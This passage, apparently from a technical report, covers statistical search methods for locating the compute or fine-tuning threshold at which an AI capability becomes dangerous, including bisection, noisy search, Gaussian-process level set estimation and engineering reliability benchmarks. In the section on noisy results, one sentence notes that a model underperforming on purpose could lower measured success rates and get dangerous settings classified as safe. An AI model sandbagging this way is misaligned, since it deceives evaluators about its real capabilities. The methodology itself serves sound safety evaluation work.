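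An attacker doesn't have to use a whole budget, so part of the monotonicity assumption holds automatically. Someone with 10,000 training examples can train on only 3,000 of them, so if 3,000 are enough to get the capability, anyone with a larger budget can get it too. But a failure with 10,000 examples doesn't show that 3,000 would fail. When capability isn't monotone, bisection's mistakes about an attacker's budget are therefore all cases where it labels a dangerous budget safe.

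The search can still work with a few exceptions to monotonicity. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) analyses a version that tests a random position from the middle third of those remaining, so it is unlikely to test an exception. If a fraction ε of all positions break the pattern, then with probability 1 − δ the result is wrong on at most a fraction 10ε/δ of positions. At δ = 10%, one exception per thousand positions gives a limit of 10%, but one per hundred gives 100%, which guarantees nothing. On an axis with 13 positions, a single exception is 8% of the positions, which is too many for the guarantee to help at this δ.

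### What a run of failures rules out

When results depend on chance, a configuration with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p after n failures is the value that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For twenty failures, this formula gives the 14% limit mentioned earlier, and for five it gives 45%. For larger n the limit is close to 3/n. An evaluator whose threshold p* is 20% therefore can't call a configuration safe after five failures, since its true success probability could be more than twice the threshold. It takes 14 failures to bring the limit below 20%.

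### A campaign with three scaffolds

Suppose the evaluator wants to find the boundary for three scaffolds, using the same 13 amounts of fine-tuning data. Testing every combination five times would take 3 × 13 × 5 = 195 evaluation runs, while bisecting within each scaffold would take at most 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. Each amount of data also needs its own training run. If the same fine-tuned models work in every scaffold, the full grid needs 13 training runs, while the three searches need at most nine in total. This is because all three start at the seventh amount, and only two amounts can come second, so at least two searches share that one as well.

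This saving comes with the risk that one wrong test result will misdirect the search. Suppose the evaluator counts at least one success in five runs as evidence of the capability. A configuration with a 20% chance of success per run fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The search then wrongly moves to larger amounts of data and reports a boundary that is too high. This is false safety, and plain bisection cannot correct it. If all three scaffolds have a 20% success probability at the seventh amount, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the three searches goes wrong on its first test.

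How far a miss at the seventh amount moves the reported boundary depends on the rest of the curve. If p first reaches 20% at the seventh amount and then climbs steeply, the later tests will almost all succeed and the search will end at the eighth, one step too high. If p first reaches 20% at the third amount and then levels off, the same miss puts the reported boundary at least five steps too high.

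Running each test 14 times reduces the chance of missing a configuration with p = 0.2 to 4%, and the campaign needs at most 168 runs, still fewer than the grid. But more runs also make a lucky success below the threshold more likely. A configuration with p = 0.05 produces at least one success in 23% of five-run tests and 51% of 14-run tests. In effect, the one-success rule places the boundary where p passes about 13% with five runs, and about 5% with 14. A developer who considers wrongly declaring a configuration safe much worse than a false alarm may accept the extra false alarms.

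One advantage of the grid is that its results would show whether success fell as the amount of data rose. Bisection assumes that it doesn't, but tests too few amounts to check.

### Noisy bisection

An evaluator can avoid irreversible mistakes by keeping a probability for every possible position of the boundary. Castro and Nowak describe a method that starts with equal probabilities, runs one evaluation at the median, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

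For example, suppose the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and runs succeed 80% of the time above it and 20% of the time below it. A success at 0.5 raises the probability that the boundary lies below 0.5 from 50% to 80%. The next run is at the new median, 0.3125. If it fails, the probabilities become 20% for a boundary below 0.3125, 48% for one between 0.3125 and 0.5, and 32% for one above 0.5. The probability of a boundary above 0.5 therefore falls to 20% after the first run and rises to 32% after the second, so later runs can still correct for a misleading first success.

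Burnashev and Zigangirov proved an error bound for a version of this method that tests only points on a grid. If the boundary may lie in any of m equal intervals, and the success probability is always at least c away from one half, the chance of choosing the wrong interval after n runs is at most

m × (½ + ½√(1 − 4c²))ⁿ.

With 14 intervals and success probabilities of 80% and 20%, c is 0.3, and 54 runs bring the bound below 5%. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, c is 0.1 and it takes 555 runs.

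In both cases the success probability jumps at the boundary. If it rises gradually instead, tests near the threshold are the least decisive, because a configuration just above p* behaves almost exactly like one just below. With p* at 20%, an estimate from n runs has a standard error of about 0.4/√n. A difference of ten percentage points equals two standard errors after 64 runs, a difference of five points after 256, and a difference of one point after 6,400. Bisection makes this worse because it moves closer to the boundary with every step, so its last tests are usually the hardest to decide. However, mistakes in those tests also move the reported boundary the least.

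Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a more forgiving goal. They compare the problem to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where doses close to the answer are very hard to tell apart. Their method has to find only a pair of neighbouring levels between which the success probability comes within ε of the threshold τ. For n levels, the number of runs is roughly

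2τ(1 − τ)/ε² × ln n.

For a 20% threshold, a tolerance of five percentage points in p and 13 compute levels, this is about 330 runs per scaffold. Dividing the compute axis into a million levels instead of 13 would increase the number of runs only to about 1,770, whereas halving the tolerance would quadruple it.

The formula is most accurate for long lists of levels, and it leaves out terms that depend on the required confidence. Gretta and Price also prove that no method can do substantially better on long lists. In their experiments with a tolerance of ten points, the new method needed fewer runs than bisection with repeats when there were at least 1,000 levels, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion. An evaluator testing 13 amounts of data may lose little by using bisection with repeats. Theoretical improvements can be misleading, since Gretta and Price estimate that the better of two earlier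 algorithms would beat bisection with repeats only for lists longer than 10 to the power 10¹¹.

### Several inputs at once

With two or more inputs, the boundary is a curve or surface instead of a point. Castro and Nowak compare how fast active and passive sampling can find it. In active sampling, each test can depend on earlier results, while in passive sampling all tests are fixed in advance. Each test is a single pass-or-fail run, and the boundary is where the success probability crosses one half.

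Noise enters through a number κ. At a small distance r from the boundary, the success probability differs from one half by an amount proportional to r^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the probability jumps at the boundary. If κ is 2, it crosses in a straight line, and if κ is larger, it is almost flat there. The smoothness of the boundary enters through a number α. A boundary with α = 1 has a limited slope but may have corners, and one with α = 2 also changes direction gradually. With d inputs and ρ = (d − 1)/α, the fastest possible rates at which the error can fall are:

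- active sampling: n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2))
- passive sampling: n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1))

The error is the size of the misclassified region, with each point weighted by how far its success probability is from one half. With one input and a success probability that crosses one half linearly, the error after n evaluations falls as n⁻¹ with active sampling and as n^(−2/3) with passive sampling. Castro and Nowak also give an active method that achieves the active rates up to logarithmic factors.

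The κ-th root of the error is the typical distance between the estimated and true boundaries. The table shows the factor by which the number of runs must grow to halve this distance.

| Inputs | Boundary smoothness α | Jump, active | Jump, passive | Straight-line crossing, active | Straight-line crossing, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | a fixed number of extra runs | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
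| 4 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11 | 23 |

In every row with more than one input, active sampling halves the growth factor. This compounds, so when the distance is reduced tenfold, the factor by which the number of evaluations grows is ten times smaller with active sampling than with passive sampling. When α is 1, each additional input doubles the growth factor for both kinds of sampling, so active sampling over four inputs, for example, has the same growth factor as passive sampling over three. As κ grows and the success probability flattens near the boundary, this advantage matters less relative to the total number of evaluations.

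These rates also apply to thresholds other than one half. For a threshold of 20%, the evaluator could relabel a random 37.5% of failures as successes, which moves the crossing point to 50% but adds noise. The rates describe only how the number of evaluations grows. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) notes that rates of this kind don't determine the constants, so an evaluator can't use them to set a budget for a particular evaluation. It also finds that an active learner can't reliably recognize regions where both classifications are almost equally good, and so can't tell when to stop sampling them. A broad plateau with success probabilities close to p* would be such a region.

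With several inputs, the active method runs a set of one-dimensional searches. An AI evaluator could choose a few amounts of fine-tuning data, search along the compute axis for the boundary at each one, and draw a curve through the results. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, use the same idea to trace the edge of wildfire smoke. On real air-quality data, their method had about a fifth of the error of competing algorithms at less than half the cost, which included the distance a sensor had to travel. For AI evaluators, changing the amount of fine-tuning data adds a comparable expense because it takes another training run. Searching along compute at a fixed amount of data avoids that expense. The approach assumes that each search line crosses the boundary only once.

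Even exact measurements wouldn't remove the cost of extra inputs. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, assume that each test reveals the function's value without noise. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes, tests a few points in each, and discards every box whose values must be too far from the threshold, given the assumed smoothness. It then divides the remaining boxes and repeats. In the worst case, the number of tests is of the order of

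(1/ε)^(d/β),

where ε is the tolerance in the function's value and β, at most 2, measures the function's smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, that is 100 tests for two inputs and 10,000 for four, ignoring constants. With β = 2, the figures are 10 and 100.

Mapping the boundary takes many tests because it normally has d − 1 dimensions and the tests have to cover all of it. Bachoc and colleagues contrast this with searching for a function's maximum, which is typically a single point. Finding that point takes between roughly log(1/ε) and (1/ε)^d tests, depending on the function's shape near it. An evaluator who wants only the cheapest configuration at which p reaches p* is also looking for a point, and may need far fewer tests than someone mapping the whole boundary. This is not guaranteed, because in the worst case the cheapest configuration could be anywhere.

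### What monotonicity buys

If capability never falls as any input rises, a single test can classify many configurations. Suppose a model passes the threshold with a million tokens and 1,000 training examples. Every configuration with at least as much of both also passes it. If the model instead falls below the threshold with those inputs, so does every configuration with no more of either.

If tests are error-free, an evaluator can find the boundary on a grid of 13 token budgets and 13 amounts of training data by starting with the largest token budget and the smallest amount of data. If this configuration is safe, so are all smaller token budgets with that amount of data, and the evaluator moves to the next larger amount. If it is dangerous, so are all larger amounts of data with that token budget, and the evaluator moves to the next smaller budget. Each test settles the rest of a row or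 column, so finding the complete boundary takes at most 25 tests, compared with up to 52 for bisecting each row separately and 169 for testing the whole grid.

Engineers use the same property to bound a failure probability. The probability of the region that tests have shown to fail is a lower bound, and the probability of everything not yet shown to be safe is an upper bound. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) describes these bounds as deterministic because they don't depend on a statistical model. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of failure probabilities* (2010) assumes little else about the failure surface beyond a basic form of continuity. AI evaluators, however, would be uncertain how to classify each tested configuration, so the bounds would hold only with some probability.

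The benefit shrinks as inputs are added. If all inputs run from 0 to 1, a test at the centre classifies a quarter of the space with two inputs, a sixteenth with four, and less than a thousandth with ten.

Cheshire and colleagues measure the value of such assumptions when results are noisy. They consider K levels along one axis and a fixed number of runs. Their measure of error is the largest gap between the threshold and the success probability of any misclassified level. Turned around, their results give the number of runs needed to bring this gap down to ε in the worst case:

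| Assumption about the K levels | Runs needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| None | K log K / ε² |
| Success rises and then falls | K / ε² |
| Success never falls | log K / ε² |
| Each step adds no more than the one before | log log K / ε² |

With 13 levels, a search that doesn't assume monotonicity needs about 13 times as many runs as one that does. Assuming that success rises once and then falls reduces this factor to about five. The search still needs more runs than under monotonicity because it first has to find the peak, which may be narrow. The assumption in the last row would save the most runs, but it is a poor fit for a capability that stays near zero before rising.

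The first row also applies to scaffolds, which have no natural order. Cheshire and colleagues prove that when the options have no known relationship to one another, dividing the runs equally among them does as well in the worst case as any adaptive strategy, up to a constant. An evaluator can still save runs by adapting if some scaffolds turn out to be clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but there is no guarantee that any will.

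### Guarantees for Gaussian-process searches

A search that uses a Gaussian process can assume smoothness instead of monotonicity. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos and colleagues, 2013) gave an early guarantee for this kind of search. Its algorithm keeps an interval of plausible values for each candidate and narrows it as results come in. Once the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, give or take a tolerance ε, the algorithm classifies the candidate and stops considering it. It next tests the candidate whose interval extends furthest past the threshold on both sides, a rule closely related to the straddle heuristic.

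With probability at least 1 − δ, every misclassified candidate has a true value within ε of the threshold. An evaluator can therefore lower the search threshold to make errors more likely to be false alarms than missed dangers. If p* is 20% and ε is five percentage points, the evaluator could run the search with a threshold of 15%. The guarantee would then cover every candidate above 20%, but candidates with true values as low as 10% could trigger false alarms.

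For a common smooth kernel, the squared exponential, the number of tests T has to satisfy

T/(log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²,

where C depends on δ, the kernel and the set of candidates. If C were 1 and ε were 0.1, T would be about 176,000 for one input and 5.9 million for two. The algorithm can stop much earlier in practice, but these figures show that the theorem is of little use for setting a budget.

The numbers are large partly because the intervals have to hold for every candidate and every round of testing at once, which makes them very wide. With 120 candidates and δ = 5%, the intervals at the fiftieth test extend 5.7 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, compared with 1.96 in the straddle heuristic.

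Later researchers relaxed some of the restrictions. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) allows the cost and noise of a test to vary from point to point, which suits an evaluator whose training runs cost more than prompts. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (Shekhar and Javidi, 2019) proves tighter bounds for many kernels by dividing the space more finely near the boundary. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require a finite list of candidates. Its guarantee applies to each point separately, so a 95% probability of being right about any one configuration doesn't mean a 95% probability that the whole map is right. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (2026) extends the theory to a method for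 many inputs, but its guarantee covers only the space outside the small regions that the method searches most closely.

All of these guarantees rely on a Gaussian-process model of the unknown function, and most require the evaluator to know the model's kernel in advance. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) point out that evaluators generally don't have this knowledge. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, they use the data to construct a range of plausible kernel settings and widen the error bounds to cover it. An evaluator with few results would have little data for constructing that range.

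Another branch of the theory treats the function as fixed instead of random, but requires an upper limit on its norm, a number that measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive such a limit from what they typically know about a system. In practice, they often set the width of the intervals by a rule of thumb, so the guarantee no longer holds. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this practice with an algorithm that is supposed to try only safe inputs. Although the test functions were well suited to the kernel, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe input. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent mistake would be to classify a dangerous configuration as safe because the surrogate's intervals were too narrow.

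Some results hold even when the model is partly wrong. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and Mukherjee, 2021) allows the function to differ from the assumed kind by an unknown amount. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) prove that their search keeps exploring even if the initial assumptions are wrong, but this guarantee only describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, so evaluators with a budget of fifty tests can't rely on it.

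Sudden jumps violate the smoothness assumption most directly. If the success probability goes from 2% to 60% in one step, no configuration has a success probability of exactly 20%. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, explain that there can then be a clear boundary even though no point is exactly at the threshold. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel tends to fit a gradual slope across the jump and may put the boundary in the wrong place. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso recommend learning only which side of the threshold each point is on.

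Such a jump makes bisection easier. In the 60-run campaign, a configuration with a 60% success probability would fail all five runs only 1% of the time, compared with 33% for one with a 20% success probability. A configuration just below the jump, with a 2% success probability, would cause a false alarm about 10% of the time.

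## Engineering benchmarks, noisy results and pass-or-fail results

Engineers find out how many tests a search will take on an ordinary problem by running their methods on problems whose correct answers they already know. An evaluator can't get this number from worst-case theory.

### A benchmark of 39 methods

Moustapha and colleagues divided active-learning methods into four parts: a surrogate, a way to estimate the failure probability from it, a learning function and a stopping rule. They combined common choices for each part into 39 methods and ran them on 20 problems. The surrogates included an ordinary Gaussian process, a polynomial, and PC-Kriging, which uses a polynomial for the overall trend and a Gaussian process for local corrections. They ran nearly every pairing of method and problem 15 times, each time from different initial tests, for about 11,700 analyses in total.

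The problems had 2 to 100 inputs, and their failure probabilities ranged from 3% down to about one in eight million. Eighteen were formulas, and the other two used a simulation of a transmission tower made of 172 bars. Each method began with ten tests or two per input, whichever was more, and could then run as many as 100 more, plus another ten per input.

The table compares these limits with roughly how many evaluations it takes to test the real function directly. Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. For example, it splits a probability of one in a thousand into three steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The direct version in the benchmark used 1,000 samples per step. The last column gives the number of samples that plain Monte Carlo needs for a standard error of 5% of the estimate.

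| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Limit for surrogate methods | Direct subset simulation | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, common failure | 2 | 3.1% | 130 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Transmission tower, excessive sway | 11 | 0.058% | 232 | 4,000 | 690,000 |
| Formula, many inputs | 100 | 0.038% | 1,300 | 4,000 | 1.1 million |
| Formula, very rare failure | 2 | 0.000013% | 130 | 7,000 | 3 billion |

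With 20 runs per configuration, 130 tests would cost an AI evaluator 2,600 runs.

Moustapha and colleagues measured accuracy on the reliability index β, which is −Φ⁻¹(P_f), so a failure probability of 0.135% has an index of 3. They ranked the methods by relative error in β, by number of tests, and by the error multiplied by the number of tests relative to the median for that problem. In the ranking by tests, they placed any analysis with an error above 5% last. If the true index is 3, an estimate within 5% can still put the failure probability anywhere from 40% too low to 62% too high. On most problems, though, the median error in β was below 1%.

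No method was best on every problem, but the choice of surrogate made a clear difference. PC-Kriging accounted for about half of the top places. U did better than expected feasibility, and subset simulation did slightly better than the other ways of estimating the failure probability. The two direct methods, subset simulation and importance sampling without a surrogate, ranked last on the number of tests and below more than half of the surrogate methods on accuracy. Surrogate methods can be more accurate because surrogate predictions take almost no compute, so they could use 100,000 samples per step of subset simulation where the direct version used 1,000.

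The best stopping rule depended on the goal. Stopping once β stabilized saved tests, while waiting until the surrogate's error bounds on β were narrow gave more accurate answers. An AI evaluator worried about wrongly judging a system safe has reason to run the extra tests the second rule requires, at least when there are few inputs. With 20 or more inputs, the Gaussian process's uncertainty hardly shrank as tests were added, and ordinary Kriging performed poorly.

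Nearly every method did worse when failures were very rare. One of the hardest problems had only two inputs but four separate failure regions, with a combined probability of less than one in a million. Moustapha and colleagues also ran their three estimation techniques on the true functions, without surrogates. Plain Monte Carlo failed on three problems, and importance sampling, which concentrates its samples around the most probable failure point, failed on four. They concluded that the surrogates were never the main cause of failure. But they list no such failures for subset simulation, so this reasoning doesn't account for errors by the methods that used it.

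### How far the results carry over

Benchmarks like this one can show which methods waste tests and which kinds of problem the methods fail on. They are weaker evidence about how many tests an AI evaluator would need, because all the inputs are numbers, the same input always gives the same result, and the engineers can check the final answer against millions of quick samples. An AI evaluator has to compare scaffolds that have no natural order, gets results that vary randomly between runs, and can't run enough tests to produce a reference answer.

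Some of the benchmark problems also come from the papers that introduced or developed the competing methods, including two from the AK-MCS paper and others from papers on EGRA and PC-Kriging. Researchers may have adjusted their methods until they worked on these problems.

A blind contest partly addresses this concern. In 2019 the Dutch research organization TNO put 27 problems on a server that accepted input points and returned only the values of g. Nine research groups took part. Moustapha and colleagues entered a combination of PC-Kriging, subset simulation and U, which was both the most accurate and most efficient entry on 24 of the problems. But 11 of the 20 problems in their own benchmark came from TNO's collection, so the contest tested the combination on hidden functions of a familiar kind.

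### Confident searches that miss part of the boundary

A learning function divides its tests between exploitation, which refines the boundary already found, and exploration, which looks for more of the boundary elsewhere. Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, treat these as two separate goals. At each step they keep only the candidates that no other candidate beats on both closeness to the predicted boundary and uncertainty. This usually leaves fewer than 0.2% of a million candidates, and a second rule picks one of them. One version of that rule always balances the two goals evenly. An adaptive version explores while the estimated failure probability is still changing a lot and exploits once the estimate settles.

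They compared five learning functions on six problems, with 15 different starts and 200 tests per run. The table shows the median number of tests each function needed to bring the error in β below 0.1% and keep it there for several tests in a row. The "four-branch" function has two inputs and four failure regions, one on each side of a safe centre. Two of the regions have straight edges, and a constant k sets how far they are from the centre.

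| Learning function | Four-branch, k = 6 | Four-branch, k = 7 | Oscillator, six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | over 200 | over 200 | 38 |
| Expected feasibility | 96 | 75 | 121 |
| Even balance | 72 | 69 | 106 |
| Adaptive balance | 84 | 86 | 77 |

U was the fastest on the oscillator, where the boundary is easy to find, and by far the worst on the four-branch function, where none of its 15 runs with k = 7 met the target. U put almost all its weight on exploitation from the first test, which works well for a single boundary but can keep the search in the failure regions it finds first.

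In a revision dated April 2026, Moran and Morato also recorded the surrogate's uncertainty about its estimate of the failure probability. U again missed the target in nearly all runs on the four-branch function. In U's runs with k = 6, the surrogate's reported uncertainty was low even though its errors were relatively large. An engineer relying only on that reported uncertainty would have had little reason to continue.

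Missing a target doesn't prove that a search overlooked a whole failure region, because the targets were strict. A looser target can let a search pass even when it has overlooked one. With k = 7, the total failure probability is 0.222%, and each of the two straight-edged regions contributes only about 0.023%. A search that missed both would underestimate the failure probability by about a fifth, but its error in β would be only 2.6%. Under the larger benchmark's 5% limit, it would count as a success despite missing two of the four failure regions. In an AI evaluation, the missed regions could be two scaffolds that few customers use but that would be useful to an attacker.

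The adaptive rule was the only one to meet every target in the 2025 experiments. The revision compares 11 learning functions with mostly tighter targets, and in it the adaptive rule missed the target in more than half of its runs on three test functions. A rule that moves from exploration to exploitation on a fixed schedule had the fewest misses, with 20 in 105 runs. The rule with the best average rank picks at random among five learning functions, favoring those that have recently chosen points close to the predicted boundary. U ranked tenth overall but first on an oscillator with eight inputs, so the ranking of these rules depends heavily on the problem.

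The revision also includes a function with 40 inputs and a failure probability of 0.2%. For roughly the first 75 tests, every learning function had an error of about 100%, because none had found the failure region. Most then found it and improved quickly. An evaluator with a budget of 60 tests would have stopped with a stable estimate that failure was practically impossible.

Choosing tests by looking ahead to their effects helped on some problems. One such rule, similar to stepwise uncertainty reduction, came third in the revised ranking. This rule took about three hours of computing to choose 190 tests, or about a minute per test, while simple rules like U took less than half an hour in total.

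### Noise inflates the failure probability

The functions in these benchmarks return g exactly. In *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*, Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024) studied tests that add a random error to g. They distinguish the underlying failure probability, P(g ≤ 0), from the noisy one, P(g + error ≤ 0), which is generally higher even if the errors average zero.

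In their simplest example, the strength of a part averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the load on it averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The margin between them averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so the part has a 0.135% chance of failing. If each measurement of the margin has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the measured margin has a standard deviation of 1.41 and falls below zero 1.7% of the time, more than twelve times the true failure rate. Because failure is rare, errors push many more safe parts below zero than failing parts above it.

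AI evaluators would see the same effect if they classified each configuration by its own success rate. Suppose 1,000 configurations all have a 10% success probability, and the threshold is 20%. If each configuration is run 20 times, about 133 would succeed at least four times and appear to reach the threshold. Correcting this error would require more runs per configuration or a model that combines results from similar configurations, rather than more configurations.

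Pires and colleagues take the second approach. They fit a Gaussian process that allows for noise, so errors at neighbouring points partly cancel, and they use its predicted mean as an estimate of the true g. In the example with strength and load, about 100 tests were enough without noise. With the larger amounts of noise, it took 1,000 to 10,000 tests spread over the input space.

Active learning reduced the cost, but it needed a learning function made for noisy results, because U can get stuck retesting one small area. The replacement scores a candidate by how much one more test would reduce its chance of misclassification:

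U_N(x) = Φ(−|m|/s) − Φ(−|m|/s₁), with s₁² = s²σ²/(s² + σ²).

Here m and s are the surrogate's prediction of g and its standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s₁ is the surrogate's standard deviation after the extra test. For a threshold of 20% and batches of 20 runs, σ is about nine percentage points. Suppose s is also nine points. Where the predicted success probability is 19.9%, another batch would reduce the chance of misclassification by only 0.2 percentage points, from 49.6% to 49.4%. Where the prediction is 12.5%, it would reduce the chance from 20% to 12%. U would select the first configuration and U_N the second. A drawback of U_N is that it can steer tests away from the boundary when noise is heavy.

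On the four-branch function and another two-input problem, the estimates reached the underlying failure probability after about 200 tests. Pires and colleagues then simulated a five-storey building frame with 21 inputs, which fails if its top moves more than 50 millimetres, and added measurement errors with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The underlying failure probability was 0.51%, but the errors raised the apparent probability to 1.70%. After 150 initial tests and up to 1,000 more, the median estimate was 0.73%, which removed most of that increase but was still over 40% too high. Adding several tests at a time gave better results than adding one at a time, and the team couldn't establish why.

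Noise matters most where g is nearly flat around the boundary, because a small error can then change the sign of the estimate over a wide area. An AI capability whose success rate stays near p* across many compute budgets would have this problem. The method also requires errors that average to zero. If a broken tool or deliberate underperformance by the model lowers every success rate, the surrogate will fit the lowered rates and classify some dangerous settings as safe.

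### A hidden score behind each pass or fail

The noise in a success rate is roughly normal when the rate is measured over 100 runs of a moderately difficult task. A normal distribution is a poor fit for five runs, which can produce only six different rates, and makes little sense for a single run, which either passes or fails. Researchers who study human perception have long faced this problem, because a person either notices a faint sound or doesn't. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) adapted boundary searches to such yes-or-no results.

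They apply the Gaussian process to a hidden score f(x) and convert the score to a probability:

p(x) = Φ(f(x)).

A score of 0 means a success probability of 50%, a score of −0.84 means 20%, and a score of −2.33 means 1%. A threshold on p(x) is therefore also a threshold on f(x). The score can take any value, and every value corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The evaluator can run a configuration just once, because the surrogate combines single results from different configurations.

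Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of −1 for an untested configuration, with a standard deviation of 1, and p* is 20%. The next run then has a Φ(−1/√2), or 24%, chance of success, and the configuration has a 44% chance of being at or above the threshold. That 44% would rise to 83% if the run succeeded and fall to 31% if it failed. A success would move the estimate further because it is less likely. Averaged over both outcomes, one run would cut the chance of misclassification from 44% to 28%.

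Stepwise uncertainty reduction requires this average for every candidate and for all the other configurations that the candidate's result would affect. With pass-or-fail results, the updated Gaussian process has no exact formula. But Letham and colleagues proved that, if the current prediction is approximated as normal, there is an exact formula for the probability that each configuration is above or below the threshold after a success or a failure. The formula uses the joint distribution of two correlated normal variables, which computers can evaluate quickly. The search can therefore compare many candidates without refitting the surrogate for each possible result.

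Local rules for choosing the next test measure only how much it would change the prediction at the tested point, while global rules add up the changes over the whole space. In a two-input example with 20 earlier results, the local rules chose points at the edge of the space, as the straddle heuristic did, while the global rules chose points near the threshold in the interior. One of the global rules is new, and measures how much a test is expected to change the estimated size of the region below the threshold.

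In simulations, Letham and colleagues found that looking ahead was critical for accurate boundaries when there were many inputs, but only the global rules were reliable. They also applied the global rules to measurements of human contrast sensitivity, or how much contrast a person needs to see a pattern. Earlier Gaussian-process studies of perception had varied only one or two properties of the sound or image, while this task had many more. The experiment shows that the rules can be computed fast enough to choose each trial while a person waits. A long agent run costs far more than one of these trials, so a search that is practical in a perception laboratory may still be too expensive for an AI evaluator.

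The hidden score doesn't solve the problem of a campaign with no successes, because maximum likelihood then pushes the average score towards minus infinity and the surrogate again predicts that every configuration is safe. Testing each configuration only once is also wasteful if every new configuration requires its own fine-tuning run, because repeating the test may take little compute compared with the training.

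### What a graded result adds

An evaluator who records only success or failure discards what happened along the way. A model that breaks into nine of the ten machines on a test network gets the same zero as one that never finds the first. The hidden-score model gives a way to measure this loss. Suppose each run produces a score equal to f(x) plus a standard normal error, and succeeds if the score is above zero. An evaluator who could see that score would get one unit of information about f(x) from each run, meaning that n runs estimate it with a variance of 1/n. An evaluator who sees only pass or fail gets

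I = φ(f)² / (p(1 − p)),

where φ is the standard normal density. This is known as the Fisher information.

| Success probability | Information from one pass-or-fail run | Pass-or-fail runs equal to one graded run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.072 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

Graded results therefore help most when success is rare, because nearly every pass-or-fail run is then an uninformative failure. At a threshold of 20%, a perfect grade would only halve the number of runs. These figures are upper limits on the saving, since a real grade measures the hidden score imperfectly.

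One practical way to grade a run is to count the milestones it completes. Suppose a task has ten steps, the run ends at the first failed step, and the model has a 60% chance of completing each one. It completes the whole task in only 0.6% of runs. Twenty runs will probably all fail, which would give an upper limit of 14% on the rate of completing the whole task. But those runs would include about 50 attempts at individual steps, enough to estimate the success rate per step with a standard error of about seven percentage points. Two standard errors above 60% is 74%, and a model with that rate would complete all ten steps about 5% of the time.

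This calculation assumes that all the steps are equally hard, and it can be dangerously wrong when they aren't. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 98% chance of completing each of the other eight. It completes the task in 7.7% of runs. But most of the recorded attempts would be at the difficult early steps, so the average success rate over all attempts would be about 53%. Raising that to the tenth power gives 0.2%, about a fortieth of the true rate. If the last step were much the hardest, the same method would overestimate the success rate and cause a false alarm.

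Estimating each step separately avoids the mistake, but data is again scarce because, on average, fewer than two of the twenty runs would get past the second step. An evaluator could start additional runs from a copy of the task with the early steps already complete. This would provide more data on the later steps, as long as the model does as well from the prepared starting point as it would after reaching that point itself.

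## Experiments on failure boundaries with sudden jumps

The searches described so far work best when g changes gradually, but some structures fail abruptly. For example, two bars that meet in a low peak bend slightly under a growing load, then suddenly snap through to point downwards. An AI capability would behave similarly if a model couldn't use a certain tool at all below some amount of fine-tuning but could use it competently above that amount. How often capabilities jump like this has to be measured, but an evaluator starting a search usually doesn't know whether there will be a jump.

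### How smoothing creates false confidence

The earlier two-test example shows how a smooth kernel can mislead an evaluator. The tests gave +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, and the surrogate put the boundary at x = 1. Suppose the capability really begins at x = 0.3, where g drops from +1 to −1 in one step. All points between 0.3 and 1 are then dangerous, but the surrogate classifies them as safe. It gives x = 0.5 a 94% chance of being safe, and a point just above the jump a 99.9% chance.

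Halving the kernel's length scale, the distance over which covariance fades, lowers the figure for x = 0.5 to about 77%. Both calculations use the same test results, so much of the confidence came from the assumption about smoothness.

More tests can make the surrogate's predictions worse. Suppose the evaluator keeps the original kernel, considers every multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 2, and chooses tests by U. The next three tests are at 1, 0.5 and 0.2, with results of −1, −1 and +1. These place the jump between 0.2 and 0.5. But the surrogate now predicts a g of about +3.3 at x = 1.5, with a standard deviation below 0.04. It therefore classes that point as safe with near certainty, even though the tests on either side, at 1 and 2, both showed danger. This happens because a smooth curve that bends sharply enough to pass through the results at 0.2 and 0.5 overshoots at larger x.

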